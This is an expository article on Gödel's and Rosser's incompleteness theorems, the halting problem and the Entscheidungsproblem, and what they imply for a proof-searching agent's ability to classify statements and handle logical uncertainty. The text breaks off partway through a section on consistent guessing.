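# What a reasoning agent can decide about its own theory: unsolvability, Rosser's theorem and logical uncertainty

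## Theories, proofs and programs

A theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Some statements in the theory's language have a proof from the axioms, and some have a disproof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that in a very broad class of theories, other statements have neither. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that certain infinite families of mathematical questions have no general method of solution. In the same year J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's theorem so that it requires only that the theory be free of contradiction. These results limit what an agent that reasons by proof, whether human or machine, can find out about the theory it reasons in, and how it can assign probabilities to statements it has not settled.

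### A theory whose proofs a program can check

The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, which concerns the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a name for zero, a mark for "the number after", signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical vocabulary ("not", "and", "if", "for every", "there is"). Seven axioms fix the basics. Zero comes after no number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. The other four are equations that define addition and multiplication one step at a time, such as x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, where y′ is the number after y. These seven axioms by themselves make up a weaker theory called Robinson arithmetic. Peano arithmetic adds induction: if 0 has some property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. In symbols:

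φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀xφ(x)

This is an infinite set of axioms, one for each formula φ. Having infinitely many is not a problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, we can check mechanically whether a given string has this form.

The statement "0 + x = x for every x" shows what induction adds. The axioms include x + 0 = x, but not 0 + x = x. Robinson arithmetic proves every instance, such as 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, but not the general statement. Peano arithmetic proves the general statement by induction. The axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′.

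A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B". A proof can be checked without understanding what its statements are about. In *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, Fenner (2007) describes the checker as a program that reads two text files, a candidate proof and a statement, and outputs yes or no. He estimates a student who did well in a compilers class could write it in a few weeks.

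Proofs in this sense can be far too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Several independently written programs have checked it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, although Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments.

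Because proofs are finite strings, a program can also list them. Fenner does this by going through all text strings in order of length (one empty string, 256 strings of one character, 65,536 of two, and so on) and keeping those that the checker accepts. Every proof appears at a definite place in the list, so we can ask which of two proofs comes first, as Rosser's argument requires. The last lines of the listed proofs are exactly the theorems. Logicians call a set *computably enumerable* when a program can list its members in this way, though the program may never confirm that something is not a member.

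From here on, T stands for the theory the agent reasons in. A program can list T's theorems, and T is strong enough for basic arithmetic. This usually means that T contains the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic or proves translations of them in its own language. A few later results also need some induction. Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the set theory that suffices for practically all ordinary mathematics, meet these conditions.

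### Undecidable statements and unsolvable problems

A statement is *provable* if T proves it, *refutable* if T proves its negation, and *undecidable* if T does neither. These labels depend on the theory. The law of addition above is undecidable in Robinson arithmetic but provable in Peano arithmetic, and any undecidable statement becomes provable if it is added as an axiom. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the common claim that Gödel's theorem shows there are truths nobody can prove. The theorem is about provability within particular theories, not provability in an absolute sense.

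An *unsolvable problem*, unlike an undecidable statement, is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly. The best-known example is Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Much of the literature also calls such problems "undecidable", which causes a good deal of confusion. A single question can never be unsolvable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A new axiom can settle an undecidable statement, but no choice of axioms makes an unsolvable problem solvable.

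### Three grades of trustworthiness

T is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every statement and leaves none undecidable. Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is such a theory.

T is *sound* if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Peano arithmetic is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules of inference preserve truth. A sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

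A consistent theory can still be unsound, as the addition law 0 + x = x shows. Add to Robinson arithmetic the axiom "there is an x for which 0 + x is not x". The new theory is consistent, because Robinson arithmetic cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x. It also proves 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on. So it proves that an exception exists and also proves, for each ordinary number, that this number is not the exception. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these results. The axioms of Robinson arithmetic are also true in structures that contain elements other than 0, 1, 2 and so on, called non-standard models, and in some of those the exception is one of the extra elements.

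Gödel's original proof had to exclude theories like this one, so he introduced the condition of omega-consistency. T is *omega-consistent* if it never proves that some number has a property while also refuting it for 0, 1, 2 and so on. For theories in the language of arithmetic, this condition is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness. The theory just described is consistent but not omega-consistent. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is not omega-consistent" is a more contrived example of a theory that is omega-consistent but not sound.

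### How arithmetic describes programs and proofs

That last axiom is about a theory, but the language of arithmetic can only describe numbers, so we code the theory's symbols as numbers. We give each symbol a number, then turn each string of symbols into a single number from which we can recover the string. For instance, if "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, we can code the string "0=0" as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 gives back the symbols in order. Any other scheme works too, as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

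Operations on text then become operations on numbers. For example, one arithmetical function takes the code of any statement to the code of its negation. A proof is a sequence of statements, so it also has a code, and there is a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof in T of the statement with code y. For any two particular numbers, T proves the formula if it holds and proves its negation if it doesn't, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that can be carried out in T.

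The *provability predicate* Prov(y) is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", which expresses that the statement with code y has a proof in T. Prov captures provability less fully than Prf captures being a proof. If T proves a statement A, then T also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the code of A, because T can prove that a particular number codes a proof of A. If A has no proof, T can prove of each number separately that it does not code a proof of A, but it does not follow that T proves the general statement that no number does. Similarly, Robinson arithmetic proves 0 + n = n for each particular number n, but does not prove the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x.

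Programs can be encoded in arithmetic in the same way. A run of a program up to a given moment is a finite sequence of memory states, so "program p, given input x, halts within n steps" is a relation among numbers, and T can prove or refute it for any particular p, x and n. Fenner stresses both that programs can construct and check T's proofs and that T can prove elementary facts about programs. A program can therefore search for proofs about its own behaviour.

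A statement can come back to itself in a similar way, without any word like "this". English offers a rough parallel:

> "has more than twenty words when written after its own quotation" has more than twenty words when written after its own quotation.

The sentence above describes a piece of text as the result of writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation. That text is the sentence itself, which has twenty-two words and is therefore true. In arithmetic, putting a formula's own code number into the formula corresponds to quotation.

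The general result is the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, one can mechanically construct a statement D such that

T proves: D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

So T proves that D holds exactly when D's own code has the property A. For example, if A(x) is "x is even", then D is equivalent in T to the claim that D's code is even, which T can prove or refute from the code's last digit. Gödel instead used the property "x is the code of a statement with no proof in T", which makes D equivalent in T to the claim that D has no proof in T.

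The lemma establishes only that T proves D equivalent to A(⌜D⌝). For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about the common description of D as a statement that asserts something about itself. D and A(⌜D⌝) are different strings, and the lemma does not show that they have the same meaning. The later arguments need only the equivalence.

### What a finite search can settle

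Three classes of arithmetic statements matter for what follows, and they differ in how much a finite amount of checking can reveal about them. A property of numbers is *checkable* if a program can test whether any given number has it and always finishes.

A *Sigma-1* statement has the form "some number has this checkable property". "This program halts" is an example, since it means "there is an n such that the program stops within n steps". "A has a proof in T" is another. If a Sigma-1 statement is true, checking each number in turn eventually finds one with the property, and the successful check can be written out as a proof in T. T therefore proves every true Sigma-1 statement.

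Even if T is consistent, it may also prove false ones. The odd extension of Robinson arithmetic, for example, falsely proves that 0 + x differs from x for some x. In effect, it proves that a never-ending search ends. A theory that never makes this kind of mistake is *1-consistent*. Fenner calls this property computational soundness and states it in terms of programs: if T proves that a program halts, the program does halt. Omega-consistency implies 1-consistency, which is all that Gödel's proof requires.

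A *Pi-1* statement has the form "every number has this checkable property". One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have verified it for all even numbers below 4 × 10¹⁸ but have not proved it. One counterexample would refute the conjecture, but no finite number of successful checks can confirm it. If the conjecture were false, T would refute it with a counterexample, so if it is undecidable in T, it is true.

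Finite checking is not enough to prove or refute a *Pi-2* statement, which has the form "for every number x there is a number y such that x and y stand in this checkable relation". An example is "this program halts on every input", meaning that for every input x there is an n such that the program stops within n steps. Watching it halt on a million inputs doesn't prove that it will halt on the next. If it fails to halt on input 7, it runs forever, and we can't establish that just by observing the run for a finite time. The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a pair of primes above it that differ by 2, is also a Pi-2 statement.

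### The agent's task

The task is to determine correctly, in finitely many steps, whether any given statement in the language of T is provable, refutable or undecidable. If T is consistent, exactly one of the three answers is right.

The agent can confirm two of the three answers whenever they are correct. It goes through the list of proofs and answers "provable" if it finds a proof of the statement, or "refutable" if it finds a disproof. The third answer is the difficult one. "A is undecidable in T" is a Pi-1 claim, which says that no number codes a proof or a disproof of A. If the agent has checked a trillion proofs without finding either, the statement may be undecidable, or the next proof on the list may settle it. In 2007, Fenner named Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and the generalized Riemann hypothesis as questions that might stay open forever. The third was settled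 in November 2026, because Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also covers the generalized version.

If a consistent theory leaves no statement undecidable, every search ends, so the agent can sort every statement if it waits long enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of such theories include the arithmetic of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, the arithmetic of the real numbers with both, and Euclidean geometry. But if T is consistent and contains the basic arithmetic of the natural numbers with both operations, no program can sort all its statements.

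An agent in this position might assign a probability to a statement instead of deciding it. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, rather than about the world. An agent that knows a definition of pi but has not computed its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is logically uncertain whether that digit is a 7, although the definition fixes the answer and T can prove it. The agent does not even know whether T can prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture.

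## Why no program can sort statements into provable, refutable and undecidable

### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of logic is valid, meaning true for any objects and any interpretation of its predicates. This is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. Gödel soon proved that every valid formula has a proof from the ordinary rules of logic, so deciding whether a formula is valid amounts to deciding whether it is provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Hilbert's school wanted such a method because a mathematician who fails to find a proof can't tell whether none exists or she missed it. Others hoped there was no such method. G. H. Hardy remarked in 1928 that a mechanical set of rules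 for solving all mathematical problems would put mathematicians out of work.

Gödel's theorem of 1931 ended the hope that every statement has a proof or a disproof, but it did not obviously settle the decision problem. The agent's task is to decide whether a statement, its negation or neither is provable in a given system. As the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman later explained, a mechanical process for doing this might still have existed after Gödel's result.

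### What Church and Turing proved

Showing that no method exists requires a definition that covers every possible method, whereas a single example is enough to show that one exists. Church and Turing each supplied such a definition in 1936.

In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which calculating means rewriting formulas step by step. The calculation ends if the formula reaches a "normal form", but some formulas never reach one. Church proved that no calculable function determines which formulas have a normal form. Arithmetic can express the rewriting steps, so he concluded that no omega-consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has a decision method for provability.

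Church's *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) extended the result to pure logic, which has no axioms about numbers. Church started from a theory that has no decision method and only finitely many axioms beyond those of logic. Such a theory proves Q exactly when logic alone proves "if all these axioms hold, then Q". A decision method for logic would therefore also work for the theory, so logic can't have one.

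Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. He argued that such machines can carry out any calculation a person can do on paper, because what the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on one of finitely many states of mind. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints the symbol 0. For each machine he then wrote a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0, so a method for deciding which formulas are provable would solve the printing problem. He also outlined a proof that his definition of calculable functions is equivalent to Church's.

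### The halting argument

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that Turing's paper never uses the word "halt" and that he meant his machines to run forever, printing digits. Textbooks usually present his result as one about halting, but Stephen Kleene gave the familiar halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the halting problem is easy to convert into the problem of whether a program ever prints a particular symbol, and vice versa. We can make a program print a special symbol just before it stops, or stop as soon as it prints one.

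The argument supposes that some program, the tester, always answers correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.

1. Using the tester, write a program q that takes the text of any program p as its input.
2. q asks the tester whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
3. If the tester answers yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the tester answers no, q stops.
4. Now run q on its own text. If the tester answers that q halts on this input, q runs forever. If it answers that q does not halt, q stops.

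The tester is wrong either way, so no such program exists. For any proposed tester, we can write down a q on which it gives a wrong answer or never answers.

### From halting to provability

Let M be a program with its input built in, and let h(M) be the arithmetical statement "there is an n such that M stops within n steps". Two facts connect h(M) with what M does:

- If M halts, T proves h(M), because h(M) is then a true Sigma-1 statement.
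- If T proves h(M), M halts.

So T proves h(M) exactly when M halts. A program that sorted every statement of T correctly would solve the halting problem, because M halts if the program labels h(M) "provable" and runs forever if the label is "refutable" or "undecidable". No program solves the halting problem, so no program sorts every statement correctly.

No program can determine even whether T settles a statement, let alone which way. Trevisan and Williams (2011) consider such a program in *Notes on Unprovable Statements*. Running it on h(M) would let us decide whether any machine M halts, which is impossible. If T settles h(M), we could search until we found the proof or the disproof, and so learn whether M halts. If T does not settle h(M), M must run forever, because T proves h(M) whenever M halts.

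The reduction also works in the other direction. A program that lists T's proofs and stops at a proof of A halts exactly when T proves A, so anyone who could decide halting could decide what T proves. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* (2011), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, shows that an agent that could tell which statements are provable in Peano arithmetic could also tell which are provable in ZFC, or in any other theory whose theorems a program can list, even though ZFC proves much more about numbers. The agent would only need to check whether Peano arithmetic proves that the search for a ZFC proof of the statement halts.

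The second fact above tacitly assumes that T is 1-consistent, meaning that it never proves that a program halts when it does not. Turing did not have to assume this separately, because theorems of pure logic are true under every interpretation, including the one that makes his formula describe a machine. Church relied on a weak form of omega-consistency, which Paul Bernays had proved for the kind of theory Church was using. Peano arithmetic is 1-consistent because it is sound. One commenter on cousin_it's post pointed to the assumption by supposing that Peano arithmetic was inconsistent. It would then prove h(M) for every M, and we could learn nothing about halting from its theorems.

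Consistency alone does not guarantee the premise. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson describes a machine M that lists all the proofs of a theory and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. For Peano arithmetic, M runs forever, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. We can therefore add the false axiom "M halts" and still have a consistent theory. The new theory proves h(M) even though M never halts, so using its theorems to decide halting would give the wrong answer for M. No program can sort this theory's statements either, but showing this takes an argument like Rosser's, which needs only consistency.

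### Three answers and two searches

Searching for a proof and a disproof of a statement can rule out the answer "undecidable" but never confirm it. If T is consistent, no other program can confirm that answer for every undecidable statement either. Suppose a program could list all the undecidable statements of T, and only those. Given a statement A, the agent could then search for a proof of A, a disproof of A, and A itself in the list, taking one step of each search in turn. Because T is consistent, exactly one search would succeed, and the agent would have sorted A in a finite time. Since no program can sort every statement, no program can list the undecidable ones. Church used the same argument, with two searches, to show that no program lists the formulas without a normal form, and credited the corollary to Rosser.

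A program can still confirm that some statements are undecidable. For example, set theory can prove that Robinson arithmetic leaves 0 + x = x undecidable, by describing a non-standard model in which the equation fails. An agent could list every theorem of a stronger theory that has the form "A is undecidable in T". If all these theorems are true, the list is correct, but it misses infinitely many undecidable statements. If it missed only finitely many, a program could add them from a table and so list every undecidable statement, which no program can do. Adding correct axioms to the stronger theory lengthens the list but never completes it.

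If T is 1-consistent, some statements must be undecidable in T. Otherwise, as Turing observed, searching through T's proofs would be a decision method. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, constructs an undecidable statement. Let m be a program that takes the text of a program x, searches for a proof in T that x does not halt on its own text, and halts if it finds one. When m runs on its own text, it searches for a proof that this run never ends. If T had such a proof, m would find it and halt. T would then also prove that m halts, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no such proof, and m searches forever. If T is also 1-consistent, it does not prove the false statement that m halts. The statement "m halts on its own text" is therefore undecidable in T.

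### No computable deadline

In practice an agent has to stop searching for a proof at some point. If it knew how long a proof of a given statement could be, it could check every proof up to that length and then stop.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether T proves A by checking whether any of the finitely many strings up to that length is a proof of A. No program can decide provability in T, so for every computable function f, however fast it grows, some provable statements of n symbols have only proofs longer than f(n) symbols. There are infinitely many such statements, since a program could handle a finite number of exceptions with a table.

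Consider an agent that searches T's proofs for 10ⁿ steps when given a statement of n symbols. If it finds a proof or a disproof in that time, it answers "provable" or "refutable". Otherwise it gives up and answers "undecidable". By the diagonal lemma, there is a statement D for which

T proves: D ↔ the agent's answer to D is not "provable".

The agent always stops, so T can verify its run on D and prove what the answer was. If T is consistent, we can work out that answer without running the agent:

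- If the answer were "provable", the agent would have found a proof of D. But T would also prove that the answer was "provable", which refutes D, so T would be inconsistent.
- If the answer were "refutable", the agent would have found a disproof of D. But T would also prove that the answer was not "provable", which proves D, so T would again be inconsistent.
- The answer is therefore "undecidable". T can prove that this was the answer, and so T proves D.

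The agent has labelled a provable statement undecidable. It stopped searching before it reached any proof of D, and one of those proofs is essentially a record of the whole unsuccessful search. If D has 1,000 symbols, the agent stops after 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Yet anyone who accepts that T is consistent can see from the short argument above that T proves D.

Giving the agent more time may let it find a proof of D, but for every computable time budget there is some statement that the agent gets wrong. An agent that keeps searching until it finds a proof or a refutation avoids these mistakes, but it never answers when the statement is undecidable.

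### What can still be sorted

None of this identifies a particular statement that cannot be classified. Church noted that, for any particular formula, nobody could ever prove that there is no way to calculate whether it has a normal form. The same reasoning applies to proofs. If A had a proof, a search would find it. Showing that no method could discover whether A has a proof would therefore show that A has none, which would answer the question.

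A proof can sometimes show that a search will never end. Aaronson and Kim (2008), in *Great Ideas in Theoretical Computer Science*, describe a program that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, trying all whole numbers x, y, z and n in order of their sum. The proof of the theorem shows that this program never stops, which watching it run could never show. A program caught in a repeating loop is easier to recognise because, as Hamkins and Nenu remark, we can tell when the loop recurs. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating themselves.

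Some whole classes of statements are manageable too. T settles every equation between particular numbers, such as 17 × 23 = 391, by calculation. In pure logic, Leopold Löwenheim found a decision method for formulas whose predicates each apply to one object at a time, such as "x is even" but not "x is less than y". Frank Ramsey found one for formulas that begin with a string of "for every" quantifiers and contain no others. But Church showed that the problem is unsolvable for formulas that begin with three "there is" quantifiers followed by any number of "for every" quantifiers. In arithmetic, a single "there is" in front of a checkable property is enough to make the problem unsolvable, because the statements h(M) are all Sigma-1.

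An agent can also allow itself a fourth answer, "don't know", and sort correctly whenever it gives one of the other three. Any such program can be improved, because once we have settled a statement that the program leaves open, we can add the answer to a table it consults. Turing described a similar situation for the infinite sequence of digits that records which machines go on printing digits forever. As far as he knew, any given number of those digits might be calculable, but after enough of them, getting more would require "an essentially new method".

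## Rosser's sentence and what consistency alone implies

The arguments that derive undecidable statements from the halting problem require T to be 1-consistent, meaning that T never proves that a non-halting program halts. Gödel's 1931 argument has a similar premise. In 1936 Rosser found a way to do without such a premise.

### Gödel's sentence

The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "x is the code of a statement with no proof in T", gives a statement G for which

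T proves: G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

If T proves G, then some number codes the proof. T proves that this number codes a proof of G, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). T then also proves ¬G by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore does not prove its Gödel sentence.

Now suppose T refutes G. By the equivalence, T proves that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, and T can prove this separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. These infinitely many results need not combine into a single proof, so no contradiction need follow. But T has proved that some number has a property while refuting it for each number, which omega-consistency forbids. An omega-consistent theory therefore does not refute its Gödel sentence either.

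If T is consistent, G has no proof. It follows that G is true, provided that the equivalence between G and "G has no proof in T" is true and not merely provable in T. In the usual construction it is true, because Robinson arithmetic already proves it. Smith (2011), in *The First Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that a careless construction can produce a false Gödel sentence. If T is omega-consistent but has a false theorem, we can build that theorem into the formula that represents quotation, and T will still prove the equivalence.

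### A consistent theory that refutes its own Gödel sentence

Consistency alone does not make G undecidable, because some consistent theories decide G. One is the theory from Aaronson's example, here called U, which adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic halts. This axiom amounts to "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", but U is consistent.

U refutes the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic as follows:

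1. By its extra axiom, U proves that Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1.
2. Every statement follows from a contradiction, and U can prove this fact about proofs. So U proves that every statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic.
3. In particular, U proves that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic has such a proof.
4. That sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has no such proof, so U refutes it.

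U also refutes its own Gödel sentence. Every proof in Peano arithmetic is a proof in U, so U proves that every statement has a proof in U, including U's Gödel sentence. Heck (2013), in *T + ~Con(T) Refutes Its Goedel Sentence*, points out that the same happens whenever we add to a sufficiently strong theory the axiom that the theory is inconsistent. Heck had not seen this observation in any textbook, and takes it to show that Rosser's version is a real improvement on Gödel's.

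Gödel's argument needs less than omega-consistency. According to Salehi and Seraji (2016), in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property*, G is undecidable exactly when T remains consistent after we add the axiom "T is consistent". U fails this condition because it proves its own inconsistency. They find a similar gap in an argument, which they trace to Kleene, about a program that searches for a proof that it never halts. Every consistent T has a consistent extension that proves its own program of this kind halts, although the program runs forever.

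### Comparing the places of proofs

Rosser's idea was to consider where proofs come in the list as well as whether they exist. Let us order proofs by their code numbers, so that "earlier" means "with a smaller code". The Rosser sentence R is equivalent in T to the claim that for every proof of R there is a disproof of R at least as early in the list. In symbols:

T proves: R ↔ ∀y [Prf(y, ⌜R⌝) → ∃z ≤ y Prf(z, ⌜¬R⌝)].

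The diagonal lemma provides such an R, because the code of ¬R is easy to calculate from the code of R.

Suppose T is consistent and proves R.

1. Some number n codes a proof of R.
2. Since T is consistent, none of the numbers 0, 1, …, n codes a disproof of R. T can check them one at a time and prove this of each.
3. T also proves that 0, 1, …, n are the only numbers up to n. So T proves that n codes a proof of R and that no disproof is at least as early.
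4. This is a counterexample to the claim on the right of the equivalence, so T proves ¬R. That contradicts the assumption that T is consistent.

Suppose instead that T is consistent and refutes R.

1. Some number m codes a disproof of R.
2. Since T is consistent, none of the numbers 0, 1, …, m codes a proof of R, and again T can prove this of each.
3. T also proves that every other number is greater than m. So T proves that any proof of R would come after m.
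4. For any such proof, m would be an earlier disproof. T has therefore proved the claim on the right of the equivalence, and so proves R. That again contradicts the assumption that T is consistent.

So if T is consistent, R is undecidable in T.

Rosser's argument differs from Gödel's in what T has to check after finding a disproof. If T refutes G, it can reach a contradiction only by proving that G has no proof, which no finite amount of checking establishes. If T refutes R with a disproof at m, it only has to check the proofs up to m. As *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version* (2014) explains, "0 does not code a proof, and 1 does not, …, and m does not" is a finite expression, and so a single statement that T can prove. If T proves R with a proof at n, the same kind of finite check applies to disproofs.

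The theory U proves that every statement has a proof in U, so it proves that its Rosser sentence has both a proof and a disproof. The Rosser sentence depends on which comes first, and the existence of both does not determine this. In *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?* (2013), a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Andrew Polonsky asked for a statement that is undecidable in U, and Heck offered U's Rosser sentence. Van Oosten (2013) explained in the same thread that Gödel's sentence would not work, because the proof that it is undecidable requires all the Sigma-1 theorems of the theory to be true.

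If T is consistent, R is trivially true because there is no proof of R for a disproof to precede. We can therefore see that R is true although T does not prove it. *An informal exposition of proofs of Gödel's theorems and Church's theorem* (Rosser, 1939) distinguishes the formal logic that the theorem is about from the "logic of ordinary discourse" in which we prove the theorem. Our argument in ordinary discourse assumes that T is consistent. T cannot prove this assumption, so the argument does not give a proof of R in T.

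*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives computer-checked versions of both arguments, written in Lean. The extra premise of Gödel's argument appears there as a separate condition that whenever T proves that a statement has a proof, T also proves the statement. U violates this condition because it proves that 0 = 1 has a proof but does not prove 0 = 1. The Lean proof of Rosser's theorem does not need the condition.

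### Undecidable statements found by counting

Consistency is also enough to guarantee undecidable statements of a different kind, based on work by Gregory Chaitin. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let K(w) be the smallest number of a program that outputs w. Salehi and Seraji prove that if T is consistent, then for every sufficiently large e, "K(w) > e" is undecidable in T for all but finitely many w.

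T cannot prove "K(w) > e" for any w. If it could, a program with a number no greater than e could search for such a proof and output the w it found. T could verify this run and prove K(w) ≤ e, a contradiction. T can prove K(w) ≤ e for at most e + 1 values of w, because only e + 1 programs have numbers up to e and each outputs at most one number. For every other w, "K(w) > e" is undecidable in T.

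So among any e + 2 numbers, at least one gives an undecidable statement. But Salehi and Seraji show that no program can find such a number for every consistent T. With Rosser's method, by contrast, a program can write down an undecidable sentence, R, from a description of T.

### Rosser's two theorems of 1936

Rosser (1936), in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church*, proves that consistency alone, which he calls simple consistency, implies that some statements are undecidable, which strengthens Gödel's theorem. He also proves that consistency alone rules out a decision procedure for provability, which strengthens Church's theorem.

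A short proof of the second result, close to one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, extends the earlier argument about an agent with a deadline. Let P be any program that always stops and answers either "provable" or "not provable". By the diagonal lemma there is a statement D for which

T proves: D ↔ P's answer to D is "not provable".

P's run on D is finite, so T can prove which output P gives. If P outputs "provable", T refutes D, and since T is consistent, it does not prove D. If P outputs "not provable", T proves D. P is wrong about D in both cases.

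The argument about P requires only that the theory be consistent, so it covers theories such as U, for which the reduction from halting failed.

### Agents with false mathematical beliefs

Rosser's theorem shows that any consistent theory leaves some statements undecidable if it contains basic arithmetic and a program can list its theorems. This holds however many false axioms an agent accepts, as long as its theory still meets these conditions. Gödel's premise alone left open the possibility that a consistent theory could decide every statement if it was wrong about which searches end.

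Consistency is also a more practical premise for an agent than 1-consistency. If the agent's theory is inconsistent, listing its proofs will eventually turn up a contradiction. But if the theory is consistent and proves that a program halts when it actually runs forever, running the program can never expose the mistake. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a limit that applied only to agents without such mistakes.

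*Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Dowek, 2023) recommends that elementary courses assume the ordinary natural numbers satisfy the theory's axioms. This assumption is stronger than consistency, but it avoids the extra work of Rosser's proof. It is sensible for a course on Peano arithmetic, whose axioms are true, but the result does not cover an agent that has accepted a false axiom.

Rosser's theorem does not apply to inconsistent theories or to weak ones such as arithmetic without multiplication. It also does not apply to the set of all true statements of arithmetic, which is consistent and settles every question in its language, because no program can list those statements.

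### Adding the missing axiom

Dowek describes how students new to incompleteness naturally make the mistake of thinking that someone forgot an axiom and that adding it would complete the theory. Since R is undecidable, the obvious repair is to add either R or ¬R.

T + R and T + ¬R are both consistent. If T + R were inconsistent, T would refute R, and if T + ¬R were, T would prove R. A program can list the theorems of each new theory, and each still contains basic arithmetic, so Rosser's theorem applies again and gives each a new Rosser sentence. T + R proves R, which is now an axiom, but it can neither prove nor refute its own Rosser sentence, R₁. R concerns only proofs from the axioms of T, while R₁ concerns proofs that may also use R.

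Trying the same repair with Gödel's sentence G shows why it helps to assume only consistency. Smith observes that any attempt to complete T by adding axioms must end either with axioms that no program can recognise or with a theory that is not omega-consistent. Adding ¬G leads immediately to the second outcome, because T + ¬G proves that some number encodes a proof of G in T, but also proves of each particular number that it does not. Gödel's theorem assumes omega-consistency, so it does not settle whether T + ¬G is complete, but Rosser's theorem needs only consistency and shows that T + ¬G is incomplete.

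The agent can repeat the repair, adding either the latest Rosser sentence or its negation at each step. Ten steps can produce 1,024 different theories. Each is consistent and has undecidable statements, and any two contradict each other. If the agent continues forever by a fixed rule, such as always adding the Rosser sentence itself, the combined theory still has a Rosser sentence that it cannot decide. This is because a program can list all of the theory's axioms, and the axioms are consistent together. A contradiction would use only finitely many of them, so it would already have appeared at some finite step.

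A *completion* of T is a consistent extension that decides every statement in T's language. If T is consistent, it has completions. We can define one by going through all the statements in order and accepting each one that is consistent with T and the statements accepted so far. Whenever we reject a statement, its negation follows from T and what we have already accepted, so every statement ends up decided. No program can carry out this procedure, because each step requires determining whether a theory refutes a statement, which no program can do in general. By Rosser's theorem, no other method can list the theorems of a completion either, because any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list has undecidable statements.

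## Guessing consistently, and why no program can do it

A completion of T has to agree with every proof and disproof in T, but it can decide an undecidable statement either way. This suggests an easier task than sorting, in which the agent answers "yes" to every provable statement, "no" to every refutable one, and either to the rest. It would never have to recognise that a statement is undecidable, which the earlier procedures could not do. No program can do this task either, and the simplest proof starts with programs instead of statements.

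### Predicting a program's output

Aaronson (2011), in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, poses what he calls the consistent guessing problem. We are given a program M that outputs "yes", outputs "no" or runs forever, and have to predict its output under these rules:

- If M outputs "yes", answer "yes".
- If M outputs "no", answer "no".
- If M runs forever, give either answer, but do give one.

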